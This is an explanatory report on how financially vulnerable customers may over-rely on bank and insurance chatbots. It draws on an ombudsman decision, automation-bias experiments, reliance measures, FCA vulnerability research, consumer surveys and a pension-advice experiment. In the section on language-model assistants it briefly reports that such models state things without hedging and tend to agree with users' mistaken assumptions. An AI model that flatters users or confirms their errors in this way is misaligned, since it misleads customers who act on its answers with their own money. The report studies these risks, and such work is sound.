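# Overreliance on bank and insurance AI assistants by financially vulnerable customers

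## What overreliance means, and who is at risk

Banks, insurers and lenders now answer many customers through chatbots and voice assistants. Customers can use them to check a balance, query a payment or find out whether a policy covers a burst pipe, and the assistants often handle simple requests well. One risk is overreliance, which occurs when a customer accepts or acts on an answer that is wrong or unsuitable for them. Psychologists studied this problem among users of cockpit automation long before banks had chatbots. In finance, the concern centres on customers whom a mistake would hurt most, such as those who are ill, recently bereaved or short of money, or who find financial language hard to follow.

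On 19 March 2025 a UK credit card customer, Mr C, opened Santander's online chat, where an agent wrongly told him that he had overpaid his card and could move the surplus to his bank account. Because of this answer, £1,330.93 went into his bank account, and he seems to have spent it. He also kept buying things on the card while making only one small payment, until the balance was twice his credit limit. When he complained, Santander apologised, offered £400 and agreed to reverse the over-limit charges, but he still owed the money.

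The story comes from *DRN-5822438*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that rules on disputes between customers and financial firms. The ombudsman, Paul Cronin, thought Santander's offer was fair. He expected a customer told of an unexpected credit balance to check it before spending the money. Mr C had by then told the ombudsman service that he has ADHD and mental health problems and struggles to process complex financial information, which Santander apparently did not know. The decision therefore depended partly on whether Mr C should have made a check that is unusually hard for him.

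Cronin wrote of an "agent", which could mean a member of staff or a program. The Lending Standards Board's *Customer Outcomes in Digital Communication Journeys* (2025), a mystery-shopping review of webchat at ten UK banks and lenders, treats chatbots and live chat as separate channels, but a complaint file may not record which one the customer used. American Banker's *AI use in customer service faces legal challenges that could hit banks* describes an airline case that certainly involved software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares and read in its reply that he could apply for the discount retroactively. He bought his ticket, and the airline later refused the discount.

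### Trust, use and dependence

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something a person does, either adopting a wrong output or handing over a task they should have kept. To identify a case of overreliance, one therefore needs to know what the customer did and whether the answer was any good, but not how the customer felt about the assistant.

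In finance, the second of those is often harder to settle, because an answer can be accurate but unsuitable. For example, an accurate description of a two-year fixed savings account is a bad answer for someone who will need the money before the two years are up.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. People can have either without the other. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may have to rely on a system they think poorly of. Bank customers can easily end up in that position, since the chatbot may be the only service available late at night. Survey responses expressing distrust of chatbots are therefore weak evidence of what customers will do with a chatbot's answer.

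Use is how often a person turns to the assistant, and dependence is the inability to manage without it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "overdependence" as a pattern that builds up as people keep substituting a system for their own judgement, whereas overreliance happens with individual answers. A customer who asks the bank's assistant for her balance every morning uses it heavily, and if she can no longer read a statement, she also depends on it. But she has not over-relied on it if every balance was right.

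### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to commission errors, where people act on a wrong output, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

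If the agent in the Santander chat was software, Mr C made a commission error. Omission errors are harder to notice. For example, a customer might ask how to move £500 from her current account into savings, get correct instructions, and assume she can spare the money because the assistant didn't warn her otherwise.

An early experiment, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, measured both. In it, 80 undergraduates worked through a flight simulation with 100 events that called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to press. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six more. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that their gauges were always accurate. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18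 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six.

Even so, the students who had the aid did better overall than the group without it, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because it helped so much on the 88 events where it worked. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed most of its wrong instructions, so excessive trust can't be the whole explanation.

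*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar pattern among 120 medical students using simulated prescribing software. In simple scenarios, compared with having no software, students missed 38.3% fewer prescribing errors when alerts were correct and 33.3% more when the support was incorrect. They accepted false alarms 65.8% of the time.

People fail to check AI suggestions partly because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which the user never consults the evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows the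 contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. A prompt to look at the bank statement might help a customer who never opened it, but it would do little for one who had read it and still believed the assistant.

None of these experiments involved a customer's own money. Skitka's students also had gauges they knew were right, while bank customers often have nothing as reliable to check against. A customer can check an assistant's account of an insurance exclusion against the policy document, but only if she can find and understand it.

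### How researchers measure reliance

In most of the experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and answers again. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice, but it also counts people who would have given the same answer without it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes both this measure and the switch fraction, which is how often people switched to the advice when their first answer differed from it.

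Where the answer is an amount, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a customer thinks she should put £200 a month into her pension. An assistant suggests £400, and she settles on £350. She has moved £150 of the £200 that separated her from the advice, so the weight is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75. Zero would mean that she ignored the advice and one that she adopted it outright. (If her first answer had been £400 already, the measure would have no value, since there was no distance to move.)

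That 0.75 doesn't measure whether she chose well. She stopped £50 short of a good answer if £400 suits her, but she over-relied if anything above £250 leaves her unable to pay the rent, and the weight of advice is the same in both cases. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with language-model advice, deals with this by counting any positive weight as reliance and separately assessing whether following the advice would have improved the person's answer.

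Acceptance rates can mislead in the same way. For example, four customers might receive the same 100 answers from an assistant, 90 right and 10 wrong, and treat them differently.

| What the customer does | Answers accepted (of 100) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects half of the wrong answers | 95 | 5 | 0 |
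| Rejects every second answer, right or wrong | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Rejects only the wrong answers, and all of them | 90 | 0 | 0 |

If a bank's assistant gives each customer 100 answers and 10 are wrong, a customer who accepts everything and one who rejects half of the wrong answers would look almost identical in the bank's logs, with acceptance rates of 100% and 95%. Yet the first has accepted twice as many wrong answers as the second. A customer who rejects every second answer has an acceptance rate of only 50%, but she also accepts five wrong answers and loses 45 good ones. Even a customer with perfect judgement accepts 90%. A high acceptance rate is therefore expected when an assistant is usually right, and it is evidence of overreliance only when somebody knows which answers were wrong. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) insists that a test must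 measure both catching errors and leaving correct output alone, which together make up appropriate reliance.

Researchers disagree about whether it is overreliance when a customer asks a question that rests on a mistaken assumption and the assistant goes along with it. For example, she may believe that her bank must refund any card payment she regrets, and the assistant's answer may assume the same. Raees and Papangelis show that the traditional scoring method counts this as overreliance, while a newer one from Schemmer and colleagues does not, because she was already wrong before she got the advice. The traditional method seems better for bank customers, because if she asked in order to check her belief, the answer led her to stop checking.

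The newer method is still useful because it gives two rates, and a single accuracy figure would hide any gap between them. It counts only the questions on which the customer and the assistant initially disagree. Suppose a customer starts out wrong on 12 questions where the assistant is right, and switches to the right answer on 9 of them. She starts out right on 8 questions where the assistant is wrong, and keeps her answer on 2. She scores 0.75 for relying on the assistant when she should and 0.25 for relying on herself when she should.

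All of this assumes a first answer, which the customer in a real chat usually doesn't have. Ibrahim and colleagues also observe that an AI's influence builds up over many turns and can come from only part of a reply. They suggest planting errors in controlled studies and tracking whether people verify what they read. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and about half of the studies listed as a limitation that they gave lay people tasks far from their expertise or with little at stake for them. We can therefore infer little from the resulting rates about how a worried customer treats an answer about her own overdraft.

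### The four drivers of vulnerability

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK and whose Consumer Duty obliges them to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, defines a vulnerable customer by susceptibility to harm. In the FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024) this is someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA groups those circumstances under four drivers:

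- health, meaning conditions or illnesses that affect day-to-day life
- life events, such as a bereavement or the loss of a job
- resilience, meaning a low ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock
- capability, meaning little knowledge of money matters, little confidence in handling them, or weak digital skills

The list does not include gullibility, and a customer with no savings may judge an assistant's answers as shrewdly as anyone. She may still suffer more from a wrong answer she fails to catch. An unexpected debt of £1,330.93 can mean missed rent for a household without savings, while a household with money in reserve may find it only an irritation. Vulnerability can raise the chance of overreliance, the harm it causes, or both, and each effect needs its own evidence. The FCA's *Treating vulnerable consumers fairly* also suggests a link with judgement, warning that vulnerable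 customers "may have more behavioural biases" that harm their decisions, though this wording is tentative.

The drivers can also affect each other. Researchers who interviewed 20 customers for the FCA found that some had several separate difficulties, some had one difficulty that had caused the rest (such as an illness that ended full-time work and the income from it), and some had difficulties that made each other worse. One woman, Louise, is offline and has rising costs, but she lives near her branch and can ask for help there. The researchers point out that if she lost the branch and had to use a digital channel, being offline would start to make her money troubles worse.

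### Why age, low literacy and anxiety differ

Older people, people with low financial literacy and anxious people are overlapping groups, but there are no grounds to expect that they over-rely on AI assistants for the same reason, or even that they all rely too much rather than too little.

Age is not one of the four drivers. Older people often have poorer health or less practice with apps, but they also have decades of experience with banks, tax and insurance. According to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, Kathryn Boyd, a 65-year-old who runs a fashion business in Ireland, asked ChatGPT about her self-employed tax and got an answer based on an out-of-date code. She noticed the error and had to correct ChatGPT at least three times. She worried about people with less knowledge asking the same question. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, not one provided by her bank, and one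 example can't show how older people behave in general, but it does show that an older person won't necessarily defer to an assistant.

Financial literacy, which researchers usually score with a few questions on interest, inflation and risk, should matter because customers need some idea of the right answer to spot a wrong one. Evidence from medicine suggests that such knowledge might help a good deal but not protect people fully. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

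Customers' confidence may also affect how much they rely on an assistant, and it does not always match their knowledge. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were less confident in their own planning ability submitted plans closer to the AI's text, as did people who were more confident in the AI. These are associations, and the task was not financial. *Knowing About Knowing* adds that overestimating one's own competence can hinder appropriate reliance. Among customers with the same low literacy score, those who doubt themselves might therefore accept wrong answers, while those who are overconfident might reject correct ones.

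Anxiety can be a lasting condition or a state that comes and goes within an hour, and the events that send people to their bank in a hurry (a blocked card, a missed payment, a suspected fraud) are likely to cause it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) notes in *Chatbots in consumer finance* that anxiety changes how people see risk and make decisions, but does not say in which direction. An anxious customer might accept the first answer that promises relief, or might refuse to believe any answer until a human confirms it.

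A reasonable guess is that low literacy mainly makes it harder to tell the 90 answers from the 10 in the example above, while anxiety changes how many of the 100 a person will accept. Age might have either effect, or neither.

### Three generations of assistants

The CFPB reported in 2023 that all ten of the largest US commercial banks had chatbots and that over 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Bank of America publishes the fullest running count, for its assistant Erica, which it launched in 2018. In August 2025, *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reported an average of more than 58 million interactions a month. *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) gives 20.6 million users and nearly 700 million interactions for 2025, or about 34 per user. By October 2026, Bank of America reported 24.2 million clients and nearly 200 million interactions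 a quarter. According to Fortune (2025), Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later lender, said in February 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents.

These figures measure only use, and none of them covers insurance. If one in 10,000 Erica interactions had led a customer to act on a wrong answer, there would have been 70,000 such cases in 2025. That rate is hypothetical, and the bank's counts can't be used to estimate the real one.

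The oldest bank and insurance assistants are menu and keyword bots. The customer picks from a list or types a phrase, and a rule selects a prewritten reply. When such a bot fails, the failure is often obvious. Fortune described an older Virgin Money chatbot that scolded a customer for using the word "virgin". Customers don't over-rely on replies like that, but they may over-rely on ones that look sensible. A prewritten reply can be right for most customers and wrong for a particular one, who may assume that the bot took her circumstances into account. The CFPB found that a customer disputing an entry on her account may simply get back the same data she is disputing, which she could easily mistake for the result of an investigation.

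Language-model assistants write a new reply each time by predicting what text should follow the customer's words. Wells Fargo announced one, Fargo, in October 2022. Their wrong answers read just like their right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues list what may invite overreliance: models tend to state things without hedging, which readers take as confidence, and they also tend to agree with the user, which is a problem when the user's question contains a mistaken assumption. All this probably strengthens automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study in its own field, medicine, that had directly tested the effect of fluent language.

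The newest assistants take actions, such as filling in an application or starting a payment. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, places the customer's possible roles on a scale. At one end, an operator uses the AI as a tool. At the other, an observer only watches what the AI does within limits agreed beforehand. Between them are, in order, the collaborator, consultant and approver. Mills places the risk that customers rely on the AI too much and question it too little in the middle of the scale, where the AI compares options and makes recommendations. Once the customer only approves, safety depends on how well the permissions were set in advance. More than half of the firms in an industry survey cited by Mills were piloting or deploying AI of this kind, mostly in limited roles and under human oversight.

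Mistakes by such assistants may also be harder to catch. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of people who had delegated tasks to AI agents, found that the failures participants considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The participants were not bank customers, but bank customers could face the same difficulty. Suppose a customer agrees in January to let an assistant move spare cash into her savings, and in June a transfer leaves her short for the rent. The assistant gave her no answer to accept or reject in June, so if she over-relied, she did so in January, by handing over a decision she should have kept.

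## Surveys of what customers trust and believe

One in five UK adults say they would let an AI act on their finances by itself, within limits they had set in advance, according to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. The consultancy Yonder ran this online survey in April 2026 for the Mills review. All 5,026 respondents had a day-to-day bank account, as 98% of UK adults do, and Yonder set quotas for characteristics including age, ethnicity, housing tenure and internet ability so that the sample would resemble the population. The questions about trust concern general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, not banks' own assistants.

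### Willingness to hand over decisions

Yonder showed each respondent one of five imagined services in three versions. In the insurance version, for example, the AI at first only reviews a customer's policies and suggests changes. It can then also renew or switch a policy if she approves each time, and finally it does so on its own under rules she set earlier, and tells her afterwards. These are the shares who said they would definitely or probably use each version, averaged over the five services:

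| Group | AI only recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor financial literacy | 37% | 28% | 19% |
| Financially vulnerable | 46% | 35% | 28% |
| Income under £15,000 | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Income of £100,000 or more | 48% | 37% | 25% |

People with poor financial literacy gave almost the same answers as everyone else. This is only mildly reassuring, because they are presumably less able to spot a bad recommendation and so have more reason to hesitate.

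Financially vulnerable people were keener than average at every level, even though people on the lowest incomes were the least keen. Vulnerability must therefore mean something other than low income here, but the published slides define neither vulnerability nor poor financial literacy. Age may be part of the explanation. Willingness to use the version that only recommends falls from 49% among people aged 18 to 24 to 17% among those aged 75 and over, so a vulnerable group with many young adults would look keen for that reason alone.

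Being willing to use such a service is not the same as over-relying on it. The descriptions did not say who would provide the AI, and answers varied widely by task. While 46% would take its recommendations on insurance, only 24% would do so on moving money between their accounts.

Other evidence on people with money worries is mixed. Nearly half of Yonder's respondents who had looked for debt advice in the past year had used AI to help, though this group was small. But *How Consumers Use AI To Achieve Financial Goals*, a survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, found that people were least willing to use AI for the problems they felt least confident of solving. A J.D. Power survey reported by the ABA Banking Journal classed 40% of US consumers as financially vulnerable and found that 51% of all respondents, vulnerable or not, turned to AI for financial advice or information.

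One UK survey did separate vulnerable customers from others, but it measured difficulty using digital and AI tools rather than overreliance on them. The Payments Association, a payments industry trade body, commissioned the polling company Opinium to survey 2,000 UK adults online in April 2026. According to its report, *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026), 59% of respondents met at least one of the FCA's four drivers of vulnerability. Of these, 17% had left a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI-powered tool did not work for them, compared with 5% of other adults. The share rose from 10% among people with one driver to 42% among people with all four. Among chatbot users, 28% of vulnerable adults said that chatbots made banking harder, compared with 19% of other adults.

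These customers mostly knew that the tool had failed them. One tried to pay a bill and got stuck in a loop with a chatbot that kept misunderstanding the request. A customer who believed a wrong answer would not have known to report it to Opinium. Only 3% of the sample, about 60 respondents, had low capability, perhaps because people with weak digital skills seldom answer online surveys.

### Older people's low trust

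Yonder also asked how far people trust tools such as ChatGPT to provide accurate information. Among those aged 18 to 24, 29% said they trust them completely or a lot. The share was 27% at 35 to 44, then fell to 15% at 55 to 64, 7% at 65 to 74 and 4% at 75 and over. The share who said such tools give reliable financial information or advice fell proportionally less, from 37% at 25 to 34 to 12% at 75 and over.

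Surveys in the United States also found that older people view AI less favourably. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 48% of adults aged 65 and over did not trust AI at all, compared with 36% of all adults. In a Deloitte (2025) survey of 2,027 bank customers, baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964) and Generation X rated their experiences with banks' own chatbots less favourably than younger people did. In a later Deloitte survey of almost 2,600 bank customers, 34% of boomers trusted recommendations from other companies' generative AI tools, compared with 55% of millennials.

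If older customers trust AI least, they would seem to need the least protection from it, contrary to the expectation that they are the ones who over-rely.

Older people trust AI less partly because many of them do not use it. Of the 3,473 people in Yonder's sample who had used AI, 28% trusted it completely or a lot, which is about 970 people. In the whole sample the figure was 19%, or about 955 people. Allowing for rounding, practically nobody who had never used AI trusted it that much. The 4% figure for people aged 75 and over therefore reflects both those who tried AI and were unimpressed and those who never used it. In a TD Bank survey of 2,500 US adults, described in American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*, use ranged from 77% of Generation Z to 30% of boomers.

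People who distrust ChatGPT can protect themselves by not using it, but customers can't always avoid their bank's assistant. Distrust then protects them only if it leads them to check the assistant's answers, which it may not. Students in Skitka's study underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Yonder's quota for internet ability should have brought in some less confident users, but everyone still had to take part online, which excluded offline customers such as Louise. If she had to start using her bank's app, she would have less practice than the people over 75 on Yonder's panel, and we don't know whether she would share their scepticism. Only experiments can show whether older people who say they distrust an AI also reject its advice.

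### What people say they do with the answers

Yonder came closest to asking about reliance when it questioned the 630 respondents who had used AI while shopping for a financial product. Between 14% (vehicle insurance) and 25% (credit cards) said they followed the AI's suggestion. Between 62% (credit cards) and 80% (home insurance) said they compared it with information from elsewhere, and 2% to 6% said they ignored it.

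These figures may make customers look more careful than they are. The percentages for each product add up to well over 100, so respondents could tick more than one answer. Someone who compared the AI's choice of credit card with a price comparison site, found nothing wrong and applied for the card might have ticked only the box for comparing. The share whose decision matched the AI's suggestion could therefore be much higher than 25%. In a Canadian study by the market research firm J.D. Power (2026), 73% of people who had used AI for financial advice said they had acted on it. The two surveys covered different countries and different kinds of advice, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since "acting on" advice could include drawing up a budget.

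Neither figure measures the rate of overreliance, because nobody knows which suggestions were wrong. People also can't report their own omission errors. A customer who never learned that her new policy excludes flood damage will say in a survey that the AI was helpful.

People also know that they are supposed to check what an AI tells them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. In the survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood that they need to check the sources it refers to, yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI told them. The last two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have held both views.

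People also check AI answers in different ways. DRCF's *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024) reports a study of 45 people for two members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators. None of the participants said they treated generative AI as a complete solution, but their checks ranged from a quick Google search to a conversation with an expert, and some said they had become more trusting over time. A survey with a single box for "compared with other sources" records all of these checks the same way.

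### False beliefs about regulation and redress

Yonder asked respondents to imagine that they had used a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for advice about investment options and something had gone wrong. It asked whether they would have the right to have a complaint considered fairly and whether they could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Only 40% correctly answered that neither remedy applied, while 39% said they didn't know and 21% chose at least one of the two.

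People who already used AI for their personal finances were right about as often as everyone else, at 39%, but they were less likely to say they didn't know (20%), and 41% chose a wrong answer. Using AI for money matters may lead people to assume that someone is responsible for it, or people who already assume this may be more willing to use it, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show which.

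The FCA's younger investors had similar beliefs. Of the 666, 44% thought that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the ombudsman or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if AI advice went wrong. Mills calls this "unprotected reliance", meaning that people trust an AI's output without understanding how little protection they have. Many participants in the FCA's eight focus groups for the review also assumed that safeguards were in place. The DRCF study suggests a reason for this assumption. Its participants thought of finance as heavily regulated and filled the gaps in their knowledge accordingly.

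These beliefs are false about ChatGPT but much closer to the truth about a bank's own assistant. Mr C, for instance, could take his complaint about Santander's chat to the ombudsman. A customer who expects the bank to take responsibility for its chatbot is therefore not making the mistake that Yonder measured, though she may still expect too much, since Mr C still owed the money he had spent. None of these surveys asked how much compensation people expect if a bank's assistant misleads them, although that seems the more useful question for bank customers.

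### The four attitude groups

Mills used Yonder's survey answers to divide UK adults into four groups, based on whether they felt confident in their ability to use AI or apps that contain it, and whether they trusted AI to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid giving misleading information. Mills treats anyone who trusts AI to do either as less aware of its limits.

| Group | Share of adults | Confident in using AI | Trusts AI on either point |
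|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 19% | Yes | Yes |
| Cautious | 31% | Yes | No |
| Over reliant | 7% | No | Yes |
| Sceptics | 43% | No | No |

The definition behind the 7% figure does not cover what people did with an AI's answers, so the figure does not measure how many adults have over-relied on AI. A person can belong to the group without ever having used AI. Mills describes its members more cautiously as "vulnerable to over-reliance". The planning experiment described earlier offers some support for this description, since less confident people stayed closer to the AI's text. But they doubted their ability to plan, whereas Yonder's respondents doubted their ability to use AI, and someone who is unsure about using apps may be confident about her pension.

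The optimists may well make more mistakes in total than the "over reliant" group, because they have the same trust in AI, are nearly three times as numerous, and use it frequently. Mills acknowledges that more confident users may rely on AI inappropriately, which makes it odd to call a group with low confidence "over reliant".

The division between aware and unaware customers is also less clear than it looks. The cautious and the sceptics, who together make up 74% of adults, are both supposed to be people who do not trust AI on either point. Yet only 56% of respondents said they don't trust AI to admit ignorance, and 24% answered "don't know", so the 74% must include many people who weren't sure. A customer who doesn't know whether a chatbot would tell her when it is guessing is therefore classed as aware of its limits, and as a sceptic if she also lacks confidence, even though she might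 be at considerable risk of overreliance.

Yonder also compared people who use AI at least monthly by how much they trust it. Of those who trusted AI to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them, 63% thought it reliable on finance, 51% were likely to use an AI that acts on its own, and 39% believed they could complain if its advice went wrong. Among the more critical users, the figures were 27%, 21% and 18%. The group more willing to delegate to AI was therefore also more likely to believe in protection it doesn't have. This is a better reason for concern than the 7%, although it too is based entirely on self-reported answers.

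### Trust in a bank's own chatbot

Survey questions about ChatGPT probably understate how much people believe their bank's assistant. Participants in the DRCF study decided how far to trust generative AI partly by looking for reassuring signs, such as a well-known provider, a routine task, human oversight and few requests for personal data. A bank's chatbot that explains a card payment has most of these. In Deloitte's later survey, 79% of US bank customers trusted information on their banks' websites when researching products, compared with 49% for generative AI tools.

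Commonwealth's *Earning Trust with Every Interaction* (2025) provides the fullest evidence on banks' own chatbots. Commonwealth, a US non-profit that works on financial security for people with low and moderate incomes, surveyed 3,075 people in the summer of 2024, with funding from a research centre at the bank Capital One. Of those surveyed, 78% trusted information from their bank's chatbot, compared with 88% who trusted information from a person working at the bank. Yet 43% called chatbots "more frustrating than helpful", so some customers evidently believe what chatbots tell them despite finding them frustrating.

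The report calls the sample nationally representative, but Commonwealth elsewhere describes it as users of financial firms' chatbots in households with incomes of $30,000 to $80,000. If the second description is right, the 78% figure excludes many of the poorest customers and everyone who avoids chatbots.

Here too, answers can depend on the wording, in this case whether the question mentions "AI" or a "chatbot". When J.D. Power's *Is Artificial Intelligence the Financial Industry's Saving Grace?* (2024) asked US customers about the output of their bank's "use of AI", 56% trusted it only somewhat and 32% not at all. Commonwealth had asked about the bank's "chatbot" instead. In separate research with credit union customers, Commonwealth found that people could be sceptical of AI and still trust the chatbot, because they often did not connect the two. An older customer who tells Yonder that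 she doesn't trust AI may therefore still trust the chat window in her banking app.

Commonwealth also found that people who trusted their bank tended to trust its chatbot. The correlation was 0.49 for trust in being treated fairly and 0.40 for trust in the accuracy of information, so trust in the bank statistically accounts for about 24% and 16% of the variation in trust in the chatbot. The report infers that trust in the bank drives trust in the chatbot, because people who trusted the bank more than its chatbot far outnumbered those who trusted the chatbot more. This does not establish causation, since the correlation could also arise if some people give high ratings to everything. It is still plausible that customers apply a bank's reputation to anything that carries its name.

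Customers who trusted their bank's chatbot in 2024 may have been right to do so. Most bank chatbots then used prewritten replies, so a customer might get an irrelevant answer but seldom an invented one. If a bank later switches its chatbot to a language model but keeps the same name and app, customers may keep trusting it as they did before, without knowing that it has changed.

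## Experiments on following AI financial advice

Researchers running an experiment decide who gets which advice, so they can measure how far it changes people's decisions, whereas surveys record only what people say they do with an assistant's answers. In the most detailed recent experiment on financial decisions, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 to invest an imaginary pension balance, showed them an AI's recommendation, and let them revise their choice. All participants belonged to a workplace pension scheme in which employees pick the investments and bear any losses, so the task resembled a decision they already faced.

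### The pension experiment

Participants first saw a table of eleven products, ranging from one that guaranteed the principal to very high-risk funds. For each product, the table gave past returns over five periods, a risk grade and volatility (how much the returns swing). Participants divided their balance among the products. They then saw the same table again, with the AI's recommended percentages next to their own, and entered a final allocation. A computer simulation projected the portfolio's value at retirement, which determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20).

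The recommendations came from two OpenAI models from spring 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Choi and colleagues gave each model the product table and the same instructions 100 times, and kept the portfolio it produced most often. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio put 60% of the money into high-risk products, compared with 20% for GPT-4o's. Each participant received one of the two portfolios at random and knew that it came from an AI, but not which model. Half also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

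Neither recommendation contained a planted error, so the experiment measures how much AI advice influences people, not how often they over-rely on it. Still, a portfolio with 60% in high-risk products and one with 20% are unlikely to both suit the same person, and participants had no way of knowing that another model would have given such different advice. Each model's own advice also varied a good deal between attempts. GPT-4 Turbo produced its most common portfolio in 32 of 100 attempts, and GPT-4o did so in only 16.

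### How much of the advice got through

The weight of advice compares a person's final answer with her own first answer, so it also picks up changes she would have made anyway on a second look. Choi and colleagues got round this by comparing the two randomly chosen groups. They imagined a line running from the conservative recommendation, C, to the aggressive one, A, and worked out where each participant's portfolio, p, lay along it:

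position of p = (A − C) · (p − C) ÷ |A − C|²

A, C and p are each lists of eleven percentages. The dot means multiplying the two differences for each financial product and adding up the results, and |A − C|² is the same calculation with A − C used twice. The conservative recommendation has position 0, the aggressive one has position 1, and an even mixture of the two has position 0.5. If someone with the conservative portfolio moved ten percentage points from the guaranteed product into Product 11, a very risky fund, their position would rise from 0 to 0.26.

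Pass-through is the gap between the two groups' average final positions, after adjusting for where people started. It would be 1 if everyone had copied the recommendation they received and 0 if everyone had ignored it. It was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), meaning that about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's portfolios. The table compares people given the aggressive recommendation with people given the conservative one.

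| Feature of the portfolio | Difference between the recommendations | Resulting difference in final portfolios | Share passed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points higher | 1.2 points higher | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.3 points higher | 2.1 points higher | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points higher | 13.7 points higher | 34% |
| Share in low-risk products | 20 points lower | 7.7 points lower | 39% |
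| Number of products held | 3 fewer | 0.8 fewer | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.07 lower | No detectable difference | None detectable |

The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility. People who received the aggressive advice took on more risk and could expect a higher return, but not detectably more return per unit of risk. With a pension of £50,000, happening to get advice from a different model would have moved about £6,900 into or out of high-risk products. That could matter a great deal to someone who will need the money soon, though it may not matter to someone with other savings and 25 years until retirement.

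After seeing the AI's recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and 95% of those who did so moved towards it. On average they made about half of the suggested change (a weight of advice of 0.51), and many also made changes that the AI had not suggested. They may have been sensibly cautious, but people also tend to follow advice from another person only part of the way, so this doesn't show that they had found anything wrong with the AI's advice. Moving halfway towards a portfolio that is much too risky can still leave someone with too much risk.

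The written rationale had no detectable effect. Pass-through was 0.41 with the rationale and 0.32 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), although a sample of this size could also miss a moderate effect. Unlike chatbot users, the participants could not question the rationale or ask what would happen if they retired early.

Some people relied too little on the advice. When Choi and colleagues asked participants to compare their first portfolio with the recommendation, 27% believed that their own had both a higher expected return and a lower risk, but only 3% held such a portfolio. People who were wrong about this changed their portfolios about as much as everyone else, but closed only about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Participants answered the question after their final decision, so some may have been justifying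 a choice they had already made.

The experiment used older models, so its results are a limited guide to assistants in late 2026. Newer models might well give better advice, and people have had two more years to get used to asking an AI about money. The finding that people move partway towards a recommendation probably depends less on the model, since participants saw only a column of percentages. But pass-through may no longer be 37%, and it might be different in a conversation.

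### Bank customers and their advisers

Choi and colleagues gave everyone AI advice, so their results can't show whether people would have followed a human more. Psychologists have studied that question for over a decade and found effects in both directions. As Choi and colleagues recount, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed a human. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", after people in their experiments preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Both findings can hold if people's response depends on the situation. For example, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output a little, and less willing to trust one with a subjective task. It is therefore hard to predict much from either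 finding about bank customers, who may never find out that an assistant gave them a wrong answer.

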